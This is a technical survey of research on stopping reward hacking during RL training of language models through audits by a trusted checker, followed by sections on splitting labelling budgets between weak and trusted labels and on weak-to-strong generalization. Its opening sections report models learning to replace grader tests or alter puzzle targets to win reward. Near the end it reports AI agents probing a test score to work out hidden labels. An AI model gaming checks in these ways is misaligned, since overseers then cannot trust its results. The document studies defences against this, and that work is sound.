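In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Shurun Li and colleagues compared audit rules in two environments. One uses LeetCode programming problems and comes from *Steering RL Training* and a later paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). A flaw in its grader lets the model's answer replace the tests meant to check it. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the flaw within 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps 79% of its answers to new problems were hacks. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

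The other environment is *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Its answer includes the solution and the test, and the proxy reward depends only on whether the test passes. The model can therefore change the problem or the test instead of solving the puzzle. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to do this. One was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which ended up hacking about 60% of the time, always by replacing the target with a number it could reach.

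Li and colleagues first trained each model without audits until about a quarter of its outputs were hacks (24.2% in LeetCode and 25.4% in Countdown-Code). From that point, they trained it for 40 more steps under each audit rule, using groups of 16 answers in LeetCode and eight in Countdown-Code. The reward in LeetCode was 3.5 for a pass and 0.5 for a properly formatted failure. In Countdown-Code, these rewards were 1.2 and 0.2. The trusted check is easy to run in both environments, so they could label every output to measure the results while restricting the labels used in training. They assume the trusted check makes no errors.

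### Where hacks gain the most

Suppose $k$ programs in a group of $K$ pass the quick tests and the rest are ordinary failures. Each pass then has the advantage

$$\alpha_k = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The factor $(K-1)/K$ appears because the standard deviation in these experiments has $K-1$ in its denominator. The table shows the advantage in a group of 16.

| Programs that pass | Advantage of each pass |
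|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

GRPO gives a pass the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group, so each check corrects the most in groups with few passes. If a group's only pass is a hack, one check corrects an advantage of 3.75. If a group has 12 passes and all of them are hacks, correcting them takes 12 checks, each of which corrects an advantage of 0.56.

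Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups in each batch by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until they use up the budget. Suppose the five groups in a batch have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 passes, and the budget is 10 checks, a third of the 30 passes. They audit the groups with 1, 2 and 4 passes, which takes 7 checks, and then audit the group with 8 passes with probability 3/8, so they use 10 checks on average.

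Let the *hack mass* be the total advantage of all the hacks in a batch, with each group's total divided by its size. Auditing a group with $k$ passes lowers the expected hack mass by some amount $d_k$ per check. They prove that if $d_k$ never increases with $k$, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the smallest expected hack mass. The proof uses the same argument that shows a limited space is best filled with the goods worth the most per unit of volume. The result covers only rules that audit whole groups, select them by their number of passes alone and give every caught hack the same reward.

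The condition can fail if the few passes on hard problems are mostly correct, because auditing a correct program changes nothing. In practice it nearly held. In 144 comparisons on saved batches from both environments, the rule was optimal in 123 and within 0.0004 of the optimum in the other 21. Early in the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of its checks found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% when the groups came in random order.

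### What a caught hack should earn

Giving a caught hack the reward of an ordinary failure can leave a group with no training signal. For example, in a LeetCode group with four hacks and 12 failures, the average reward is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 1.25, so the hacks are 2.25 above it and the failures 0.75 below it. The standard deviation is 1.34, which gives the advantages in the first row.

| Audit | Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
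|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Caught hacks earn $b$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught hacks earn $2b - a$ | −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With $c = b$, all 16 programs earn 0.5, so every advantage is zero. The audit stops this group from reinforcing the hacks, but it doesn't push the policy away from them. Hacks in unaudited groups still earn full reward.

The *reflected penalty*, $c = 2b - a$, reverses the push. It is as far below the failure reward $b$ as $a$ is above it, so each reward $r$ in this group becomes $2b - r$. This changes the sign of every difference from the average but not the standard deviation.

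Because training divides by the standard deviation, any $c$ below $b$ reverses the advantages in such a group by the same amount. In one LeetCode run, a penalty of −0.25 ended hacking just as −2.5 did. If developers audit these groups at random with probability $p$, the hacks' average advantage is

$$(1-p)\,\alpha_k - p\,\alpha_k = (1-2p)\,\alpha_k$$

The break-even rate is therefore one half for groups whose only passes are hacks, no matter how large the penalty is. The simple calculation gave one fifth for a penalty of −11.5.

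When a group also contains correct programs, even $c = b$ gives the hacks a negative advantage. With four correct programs, four hacks and eight failures, a full audit gives the correct programs an advantage of +1.68 and the hacks and failures −0.56. The reward for a caught hack therefore matters most in groups where only hacks pass, which are common among the groups that the low-pass rule audits first.

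### Results in LeetCode

The table shows how often the model hacked in the last ten of the 40 steps. An *attempt* is any answer that tries to replace the tests, whether or not it also solves the problem. Ranges cover three runs. Single figures come from one run, except in the last row, where all three runs ended with no hacks.

| Passes audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
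| None | – | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| 33%, single passes at random | −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% |
| 33%, whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% |
| 33%, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Eight random groups per step | 0.5 | 42.5% | 89.7% |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.4% | 94.0% |
| Eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
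| All | 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% |
| All | −2.5 | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% |

Randomly auditing a third of the passes barely helped, which is consistent with a break-even rate of one half. With the same budget and penalty, auditing the groups with the fewest passes ended hacking within about ten steps. This took about 1,350 checks per run, compared with about 2,600 for random groups, because the budget was a share of the passes and shrank as hacks disappeared.

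Without the penalty, when caught hacks earned 0.5, targeting the eight groups with the fewest passes did no better than auditing eight random ones. Hacking then spread to problems where most answers passed. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and by then the groups with the fewest passes held no more hacks than random ones.

With $c = b$, even auditing every pass left some hacking. *Steering RL Training* reports a similar contrast. With a monitor that recognized every hack, penalizing hacks kept them at about 0%, while removing them from training let them rise to 0.9%. Under removal, an answer that replaced the tests but also solved the problem still earned full marks, which reinforced the habit of replacing tests. With less accurate monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four runs that removed flagged answers but in only one that penalized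 them. However, when the monitor flagged honest answers, penalizing them harmed coding performance slightly more than removing them did.

On new LeetCode problems, hacks made up 49% to 62% of the answers after random group audits and at most 0.3% after low-pass audits, compared with 14.9% at the start. The two audit rules produced about the same accuracy. The model trained with random audits often solved the problem and replaced the tests in the same answer, which doesn't count as a hack. On the easiest third of a larger set of problems, it attempted the hack in 98.6% of its answers, but only 1.9% were hacks. On the hardest third, it attempted the hack in 94.0% of its answers, and 31.8% were hacks. Developers who audit only easy problems could therefore miss a habit that leads to far more hacks on hard ones.

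Countdown-Code gave a similar result in a single run. Random group audits left the hack rate at 50.1%, while low-pass audits cut it to 0.1%. With low-pass audits, the model also answered 5.3 percentage points more new puzzles correctly.

### Smaller budgets

In LeetCode, the low-pass rule still worked when it checked 20% of the passes. Hacks ended at 0.1% and 0.3% in two runs, and the rule used just over 60% as many checks as it did at a 33% budget. At 10% it failed, with hacks at 40.2% and 45.0%. The audited groups still pushed the policy away from hacking, but there were too few to outweigh the hacks that training reinforced elsewhere.

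A heavier penalty didn't make up for the missing audits. With $c$ = −11.5 and a 10% budget, hacks fell to 2.0% about halfway through the run but were back at 10.2% by the end. When Li and colleagues continued this run, hacks rose to 44.9% within ten more steps. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains much of this, since it cancels the extra weight in any group whose only passes are hacks.

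Strengthening the correction after the division did help. Li and colleagues multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1, and hacking then ended under the 10% budget with only 456 checks. They chose this factor by comparing the low-pass rule with a full audit on a large labeled sample, which required additional trusted labels. It also worked in only one run, so 3.1 may not suit other developers' tasks.

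The budget needed also depends on how early audits begin. In all the LeetCode runs above, audits began after 80 steps of training. When Li and colleagues waited until step 120 and used a 20% budget, the low-pass rule still left hacks at 31.3%.

### Predicting which audits will work

Li and colleagues also tested whether the hack mass at the start of a run predicts the run's outcome. They sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts from the starting model, labeled them and calculated the expected hack mass under each audit rule. They predicted that hacks would make up less than 2% of outputs at the end of the run if this value was negative, and 10% or more if it was positive.

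The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had recorded it before training for 16 of the 39, and it held in 13 of those. The other three ended between the limits of 2% and 10%. Two that were predicted to fall below 2% ended at 2.2% and 3.4%, and one that was predicted to stay above 10% ended at 7.9%. This last run had the penalty of −11.5, which only delayed the hacking. The researchers then recorded a prediction that it would stay below 10% as training continued, but it rose to 40.5%.

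Three of the remaining failures came from another test of heavy penalties. At a penalty of −11.5 and an audit rate of 40%, twice the simple break-even rate, random audits of whole groups didn't end hacking in either of two runs. The hack mass was −0.002, so close to zero that its sign meant little. Random audits of single passes ended hacking in one run but left it at 13.7% in the other.

The size of the hack mass was a poor guide to which rule would work best. Li and colleagues designed a rule that could audit part of a group and adjusted its choices during training. In the run that began at step 120, it kept the hack mass lower than the low-pass rule did throughout, yet hacks ended at 47.8%, compared with 31.3% under the low-pass rule. They could not establish why, but one difference is that auditing part of a group penalizes some hacks while rewarding nearly identical ones in the same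 group, which makes each update noisier.

These predictions also require many checks. For Countdown-Code, a sample of 1,000 groups contained 5,250 passes, and labeling them all took almost four times as many checks as a whole run with the low-pass rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the predictions with any simpler method.

### Unbiased corrections and their noise

The low-pass rule is biased. It audits groups with few passes much more often than the others and doesn't adjust for the difference. Developers could instead give every pass a chance of an audit and divide each correction by that chance, as in the section on reward shaping. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. If a caught hack should earn $c$, it receives

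$$a + \frac{c-a}{p}$$

With the Countdown-Code rewards, a target of −0.8 and an audit rate of 28%, the reward for a hack caught by an audit is 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.9. A hack's average reward is then −0.8, the same as if developers had audited every pass.

Weighting the audits this way works in GRPO only without the division by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has four hacks and four failures, and the audit catches one hack. Its reward of −5.9 lowers the group's average and raises the standard deviation. The caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, the three uncaught hacks +0.59 each and the failures +0.17 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, a hack's advantage is +0.03, compared with −0.94 under a full audit. *PAIR* (2026), which uses the same weighting to decide where to sample more outputs, explains that the correction and the standard deviation depend on the same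 rewards, so the average of their ratio is generally not the ratio of their averages. With weighted audits on Countdown-Code, hacks ended at 19.1% in a run with the division and below 1% without it.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in a blog post called *Audit the Group, Not the Patch*, avoid this problem by correcting the advantages instead of the rewards. As Li and colleagues describe the method, developers audit each group with some probability $q$. For an audited group, they compute the advantages twice, once from the quick tests ($A^w$) and once from the trusted verdicts ($A^F$), and use

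$$\hat{A} = A^w + \frac{A^F - A^w}{q}$$

Unaudited groups keep $A^w$. The average advantage is exactly $A^F$, with or without division by the standard deviation, but individual updates are noisy. If all the passes in a group are hacks with advantage α and a full audit would give them −α, then at $q$ = 0.28 an audited group gives them −6.1α. The other 72% of such groups give them +α, which pushes the policy toward hacking.

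The table compares the methods in Countdown-Code, all with a penalty of −0.8. Accuracy is the share of new puzzles solved, shown as the difference in percentage points from the low-pass rule in the same run. That rule solved about 52% in the two runs for which this figure can be worked out.

| Method | Hacks in the last ten steps | Accuracy on new puzzles | Trusted checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewest passes first | below 1% | – | about 1,400 |
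| Inverse-probability weighting | below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 lower | 1,225–1,355 |
| Sakib and colleagues' correction, equal audit rates | 0.4–2.2% | 8.0 to 11.5 lower | 1,429 in one run |
| Same correction, more audits where fewer programs pass | 0.3% (one run) | 1.2 lower | 1,498 |
| Full audit | below 2% | between 2.2 lower and 2.1 higher | about 5,000 |

All five methods reduced hacking, so the hack rate alone would not have revealed the loss of accuracy. On average, both unbiased methods make the same corrections as the full audit, which did about as well as the low-pass rule. Their average corrections were therefore sound, and the loss came from the noise around that average and from how the two methods spread their audits. Changing only the audit rates recovered most of the loss, but choosing those rates took the 5,250 labels mentioned above, which the table doesn't include.

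Answers cut off by the length limit don't explain the gap. When Li and colleagues let the model finish the cut-off answers from the inverse-probability runs, only 9 of 1,779 were correct. In LeetCode, the correction by Sakib and colleagues was as accurate as the low-pass rule and left hacks at 0.1%, 3.4% and 0.2%. Accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so the equal accuracy is weak evidence that the noise did no harm.

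Li and colleagues compared the low-pass rule with two further Countdown-Code runs. In one, they used the true labels to choose the groups where an audit would change the advantages most. This run matched the low-pass rule with 648 checks instead of 1,403, so over half of that rule's checks were unnecessary. In the other, the policy trained only on audited groups. It did as well as the low-pass rule during training, but its answers grew longer, and on new puzzles 34.4% of them ended without a solution. Training on the unaudited groups with proxy rewards alone may therefore have helped to keep the answers short under the low-pass rule.

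### Why Sakib and colleagues favor groups with more passes

Sakib and colleagues recommend auditing groups with more passes, the opposite of the low-pass rule. They studied a fixed collection of attempts by coding agents and trained no model. They aimed to estimate, with as little variance as possible, the advantages that the full test suite would give.

For that purpose, an audit is useful if it is likely to change the group's advantages. If 10% of passes are hacks, a group with one pass has a 10% chance of containing a hack, while a group with 12 has a 72% chance. If all 16 programs pass the quick tests, every advantage is zero, but running the full suite might show which programs are correct. Much of the uncertainty about what a full audit would show can therefore come from groups with many passes.

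Aiming for an accurate estimate means weighting all errors in the advantages equally, including those that only obscure which programs are correct. Li and colleagues care mainly about errors that make hacks more common, because a policy that hacks more produces more hacks to reinforce. An uncaught hack gets an advantage of 3.75 in a group with one pass and 0.56 in a group with 12 passes.

The two aims don't always conflict. Li and colleagues chose audit rates to reduce the variance of Sakib and colleagues' correction in Countdown-Code, and those rates were also higher for groups with fewer passes. Hacks were much more common there than in the 10% example, so even a lone pass had a good chance of being a hack. Checking a lone pass could also change more of its group's advantages than checking one pass in a group with 12. Developers who want an accurate estimate should therefore measure where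 the variance comes from in their own data before deciding which groups to check more often.

### Correcting the update directly

Developers can also leave the rewards as they are and add a separate correction to the policy's parameters. Moya and colleagues showed that the training record alone isn't enough to guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct programs, and they propose using audits to supply the missing information.

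Let $g$ be the gradient of the probability that the proxy accepts an output, and $h$ the gradient of the probability of a hack, $p_H$. Ordinary training follows $g$. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ makes hacks less likely, but it can make correct programs less likely too, because they share parameters with hacks. Suppose a policy has two parameters. Raising the first makes correct programs and hacks more likely at the same rate. Raising the second makes hacks more likely and correct programs less likely:

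$$\nabla p_G = (1, -0.5), \qquad h = (1, 0.5), \qquad g = (2, 0)$$

Moving the parameters by $-h$ changes the probability of a hack at a rate of −1.25 and that of a correct program at −0.75. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of $h$ that points along $g$:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g = (0,\ 0.5)$$

Moving by $-h_\perp$ lowers the hack rate by 0.25 and raises the correct rate by 0.25. This step is perpendicular to $g$, so to first order it leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Every accepted output is either correct or a hack, so the correct rate rises by as much as the hack rate falls.

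Training still follows $g$, which in this example raises both probabilities at a rate of 2. With a correction of size λ, the probability of a hack changes at a rate of 2 − 0.25λ, so hacks become less common only if λ is greater than 8. In general, the condition is $\lambda\|h_\perp\|^2 > g \cdot h$.

Moya and colleagues also prove a bound on the hacked share of accepted outputs. Let $D$ be the largest pressure that ordinary training puts on this share, and let κ measure how strongly the correction acts for a given share of hacks. The hacked share $s$ then changes at a rate of at most $D/4 - \lambda\kappa s$, so after time $t$

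$$s(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,s(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

With $D$ = 1 and λκ = 5, for example, the bound falls toward 5%, whatever the share was at the start.

The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy could produce during training. A language model can always write a new program, so a fixed set of audited programs can't meet this assumption. The proof still works with partial coverage if the correction from the audited hacks keeps pushing strongly enough against hacks in general. Developers can also audit each accepted output with some probability and weight the results by the inverse of that probability, which estimates $h$ correctly on average. With few audits, though, a single estimate can point the wrong way.

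The language-model test used the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which the proxy checks only the last two digits and each prompt contains a misleading hint. The starting model had half a billion parameters and answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs after 20 rounds of GRPO.

| Accepted answers audited | Projected correction | Correction without projection |
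|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 98.4% |

At the 25% rate, projected correction needed an average of only 72 checks per run. The success came from the audits, since the projection didn't improve the final result. It did make learning faster. After five rounds with full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

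This was an easy setting for the method. Copying the hint was essentially the only hack, and the starting model had already learned both to copy it and to solve the task. Each run sampled only 320 answers. The correction was at least as large as the ordinary training step, so it could strongly discourage hacks.

Li and colleagues tried the method in Countdown-Code, where it failed. When they trained all the model's parameters, the original version ruined the policy in a single step. They then adapted the projection to their optimizer, so the theorem no longer applied. With 28% of passes audited, hacks rose to 64.8% by the end of the run, compared with 15.2% without the projection. The proxy kept rewarding hacks at every step, and the projection removes the part of the correction that directly opposes that reward. In the two-parameter example, it reduces the correction's effect on hacks from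 −1.25 to −0.25. A single run with an adapted method doesn't show whether the original could work on larger models, but developers who try it should also run it without the projection.

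## Dividing a labelling budget between cheap and trusted labels

The audit budgets above count only trusted checks, but cheap labels often cost money too. A crowd worker charges less than a doctor, but developers who want ten crowd labels for every medical one may spend as much on the crowd as on the doctor. They then have to decide how many labels of each kind to buy.

### What the last dollar buys

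Let $A(n_w, n_t)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on $n_w$ cheap labels, usually called *weak labels*, and $n_t$ trusted labels, with prices $c_w$ and $c_t$. If another dollar spent on weak labels would raise accuracy more than a dollar spent on trusted ones, developers should shift money toward weak labels. At the best mixture, neither shift helps:

$$\frac{1}{c_w}\frac{\partial A}{\partial n_w} = \frac{1}{c_t}\frac{\partial A}{\partial n_t}$$

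If one side is larger for every affordable mixture, developers should buy only that kind.

A small example shows how the answer changes with the budget. It is elementary statistics and does not come from a published paper. Suppose developers want to estimate a single number. Each trusted label equals that number plus random noise with a variance of 1. Weak labels have the same noise plus an error that they all share, with a variance of $b^2$. More weak labels average out the noise but not the shared error. The best weighted combination of both kinds is as precise as

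$$n_t + \frac{n_w}{1 + b^2 n_w}$$

trusted labels. With $b^2$ = 0.01, weak labels can never be worth more than 100 trusted ones, however many developers buy.

After $n_w$ weak labels, the next one is worth $1/(1 + b^2 n_w)^2$ of a trusted label. If weak labels cost a tenth as much as trusted ones, they are the better buy until this value falls to 0.1, after 216 labels. Suppose a trusted label costs \$1. The best use of \$20 is to buy 200 weak labels, which are worth 67 trusted ones. With \$100, the best split is 216 weak and 78 trusted labels, together worth 147 trusted ones. With \$4,000, it is still best to buy 216 weak labels and spend the rest on trusted ones, but this is worth only about 1% more than spending everything on trusted labels.

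### An exact answer for evaluation

When developers only want to measure a model's average quality, the best split has a formula. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived it for a version of prediction-powered inference, in which developers buy a weak rating $G$ for every output and a trusted rating $H$ for a random share $p$. The best share is

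$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_t}\cdot\frac{E[(H-G)^2]}{\text{Var}(H) - E[(H-G)^2]}}$$

Suppose half of a model's programs pass the full suite, so Var($H$) is 0.25, and a weak rater disagrees with the suite on 10% of programs. If a weak rating costs a tenth as much as a trusted one, $p$ is 0.26 and developers need 77% of the budget they would need with trusted ratings alone. If it costs a hundredth as much, $p$ is 0.08 and they need 50%. Even if weak ratings were free, developers would need at least 40%, because they would still have to measure the weak rater's errors with trusted ratings.

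The weak rater is not worth paying for if its average squared error exceeds $c_t/(c_t + c_w)$ times the variance of the trusted rating. In this example, where a weak rating is a tenth of the price of a trusted one, the weak rater passes that threshold if it disagrees with the trusted rating on more than about 23% of programs.

Developers can save more by buying trusted ratings where the weak rater is more likely to be wrong. The best probability of buying one is proportional to the square root of the weak rater's expected squared error, up to a threshold beyond which developers should always buy. Below that threshold, they should check a kind of output with a 16% error rate four times as often as one with a 1% error rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons between two chatbots, with a small language model as the weak rater and repeated judgments by a larger one as the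 trusted rating. To reach a standard error of 0.05, the method needed about 40% of the budget required with trusted ratings alone. This result relied on estimates of the weak rater's errors from comparisons between other chatbots. The improvement was smaller when the estimates came from 200 fully rated examples of the same comparison.

These formulas minimize the error of an average, but in training, a label's value also depends on what the model would learn from it. *Large Classification-Risk-Optional Label Acquisition* (2026) shows that the best way to train a classifier is to buy labels where they most reduce classification errors. A label that carries less information overall can be the better purchase if that information bears directly on those errors.

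### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this tradeoff for fine-tuning language models in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using a range of budgets and prices. They trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether a proposed ending fits a passage. The weak labels came from a much smaller model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. They set hypothetical prices of \$1 for a trusted label and \$0.10 for a weak one.

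They trained the larger model on weak labels first and then on trusted labels for different examples. Each stage ended when performance on a validation set stopped improving, and the labels in that set also counted toward the budget. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column converts the reported shares into label counts that use the whole budget. These counts are approximate because the shares are rounded to the nearest tenth.

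| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Labels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% | 1,200 weak, 135 trusted |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 trusted |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 trusted |

Mallen and Belrose call the smallest budgets *quantity-dominant*. Developers with \$65 can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training the model, but weak labels are right often enough to improve it. Budgets of about \$257 are *mixed*. Weak labels take the model most of the way through training, but further ones add little, so developers do better to spend the remaining money on trusted labels. A budget of \$4,097 is *quality-dominant*, because it buys enough trusted labels to finish training without weak ones.

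The shares are percentages of labels, not of spending. With a budget of \$257, weak labels make up 90% of the labels but only about half of the spending. With a budget of \$1,025, they make up about 4% of the spending.

The best mix of weak and trusted labels at \$1,025 is also uncertain. Two variants of the method reached the same 82% accuracy with 90% weak labels, and in a separate comparison on five tasks, trusted labels alone were already best at \$1,024. Accuracy probably changes little across a wide range of mixes at this budget, just as weak labels hardly mattered in the estimation example once the budget was large.

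Changing the price of weak labels had little effect on the overall pattern. The mixed regime became less pronounced when a larger model, with 4 billion parameters, supplied the weak labels, because those labels alone improved the trained model more.

The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model before it could supply weak ones. At these prices, those labels would cost \$8,000, nearly twice the largest budget. Leaving this cost out makes sense if the small model stands in for a cheap labeler who already exists, such as a crowd worker, but developers who have to train their own weak labeler should include it.

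Some improvements need almost no labels. Adding two weakly labeled examples to the prompt raised accuracy at \$65 from 70% to 75%, which is most of the gain from quadrupling the budget. The quality of these examples hardly mattered, although the quality of the training labels mattered a lot. Choosing the trusted examples on which the model was least certain after weak training raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at \$257 but made no difference at \$1,025. This selection method also forces developers to wait for labels between the two stages.

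### Larger models and later work

A larger model needs fewer trusted labels, so weak labels stop being useful at a smaller budget. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 trusted labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with 10 trusted labels, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which weak labels would have helped it.

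They call this weak evidence because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained to follow instructions and OpenAI's service may include its own optimizations. The pattern also depends on the larger model already knowing the answers and mainly learning from the labels which question to answer. A large model might need as many trusted labels as a small one on a task that is new to it.

If the best mixture changes with model size, developers can't simply copy it from a small model to a large one. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a related choice, between example answers for supervised training and comparisons for DPO. On a math task, splits that were near-optimal for small Llama models were also near-optimal for larger ones, even when the two kinds of label had different prices. The exact split mattered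 less as example answers became more expensive. But these labels differ in form rather than in reliability, so the result may not apply to weak and trusted labels.

Work on neural networks that solve optimization problems supports training on cheap labels first. In *Cheap Thrills* (2026), networks learned from cheap labels, which were rough solutions, before training on the true objective. Once these labels were informative enough to give the network a useful start, improving them added little. Starting with random labels was worse than skipping this stage, and fitting the cheap labels too closely could make the later training less effective.

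Developers can also use trusted labels to correct weak ones before training. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) combines AI and expert labels at the lowest cost that keeps the share of wrong labels below a chosen limit with high probability. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a language model flags likely errors for people to correct. If it flagged errors perfectly, people would need to correct 15% of the labels from a labeler with 85% accuracy. But it missed some errors, and models trained on the resulting labels did worse than those trained on fully correct ones. Adding a 10% buffer to the human budget nearly closed this gap on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two.

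*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) extends the choice to three kinds of label with different prices. It gives each example a probability of receiving each kind of label and keeps the expected total cost within the budget.

### When proxy labels can replace expert labels

The measurements show that weak labels often help, but not which properties the labels need to be useful. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a large set of proxy preferences provably lowers a bound on the number of expert preferences needed. Its example is a model that answers medical questions, with many preferences from student doctors and a few from an experienced doctor.

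Let $\pi_P(x)$ be the probabilities that an ideal policy trained on the student's preferences would give to each response to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_E(x)$ be the same for the expert. Whenever the student's policy treats two patients alike, the expert's must treat them alike too:

$$d(\pi_E(x_1), \pi_E(x_2)) \le L\,d(\pi_P(x_1), \pi_P(x_2))$$

Here $d$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and $L$ is a constant. A student who prescribes doses that are somewhat too low, but adjusts them to the patient as the expert does, meets this condition. A crowd worker with no medical training may give the same advice to a patient with a headache on waking and a patient with a headache in the evening, while the expert orders a blood test only for the patient with the headache on waking. This violates the condition, and no correction based only on the crowd worker's answer can distinguish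 the two patients.

Weak tests can fail in the same way. One task might ask for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and another for the second-largest entry counting repeats. Quick tests that only use lists without repeated numbers accept the same programs for both tasks. If the starting model also writes the same mixture of programs for both, the proxy policy treats the tasks as identical, even though the full test suite accepts different programs for each.

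The condition on the range of answers requires that every set of response probabilities in the expert's policy also appear somewhere in the student's policy, even if for the wrong patients. A student who orders blood tests for the wrong patients can meet this condition. A student who has never heard of an electrocardiogram, and so never recommends one, violates it if the expert ever does. The student would then have to learn a new response from the expert labels, as well as when to use it.

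The remaining condition is that a small, fixed number $D$ of parameters can describe the student policy's response probabilities, with small changes in the parameters corresponding to small changes in the probabilities and vice versa. Advice that depends only on the severity of an illness needs one parameter. A general assistant needs many more, which reduces the saving. If no fixed number is enough, the condition fails.

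A 2024 draft by Zhu and colleagues split the first condition in two. It also required the student to treat two patients alike whenever the expert does. The published version drops that requirement, so a student who draws needless distinctions no longer violates the conditions.

When the conditions hold, developers can train in two stages. They first train a model on the proxy preferences, with one part that turns each prompt into a few numbers and another that turns those numbers into a response. They then freeze both parts and use the expert preferences to train a small adapter between them. In an example by Zhu and colleagues, the proxy differs from the expert only in that the log-probability of each response is divided by 5. If the expert chooses among three treatments with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy chooses them with probabilities of 49%, 31% and 20%. The adapter only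 has to learn to undo that division.

The saving depends on $D$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of expert labels that guarantees an error below $\varepsilon$ grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{D+2}$. Without the proxy, the exponent is $D'+2$, where $D'$ is the much larger dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompt. Halving the error takes 8 times as many labels with the proxy if $D = 1$, but about 4 million times as many without it if $D' = 20$.

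This compares two guarantees, and real training may need far fewer labels than either requires. Even with $D$ and every constant in the formula set to 1 and a target error of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 660,000 expert labels. The proof also assumes that the first stage has recovered the proxy policy's structure perfectly. The conditions can therefore help developers choose cheap labelers, but not decide how many labels to buy.

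### Weak-to-strong training and the price of oversight

In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, which they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. This is probably because pretraining has already taught the strong model to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the labels only have to indicate what kind of answer people want. The strong model can still learn the correct rule if the weaker model mislabels 30% of examples at random, because those errors follow no pattern. But it can also learn the weaker model's consistent mistakes, such as misreading every sentence with a double negative.

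*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) found weak-to-strong generalization in interactive tasks too, where strong models learned from a weak model's attempts, including failed ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that training can avoid weak labels on those questions. The classifier also worked to some extent on subjects and difficulty levels it wasn't trained on.

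Adding more weak labels doesn't remove a systematic error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its statistical model, training on weak labels does not converge on the correct function, no matter how many labels developers use. Mixing the weak labels with the strong model's earlier training data generally doesn't help, because that data has its own bias. The shared error in the estimation example sets the same kind of limit, and developers need trusted labels to get past it.

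A 2026 result seems to come close to removing the need for trusted labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of the larger model when trained on correct labels. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about \$18,000, and recovered 97%.

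The agents had no correct labels to train on, but they could score their predictions against the correct test labels as often as they liked. Some even worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The search therefore relied heavily on trusted labels, which developers would not have for a task that nobody can grade. Developers could still apply a method found on a task that can be graded, but it might not transfer. The best method also worked on math and coding problems, while another worked on math but not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

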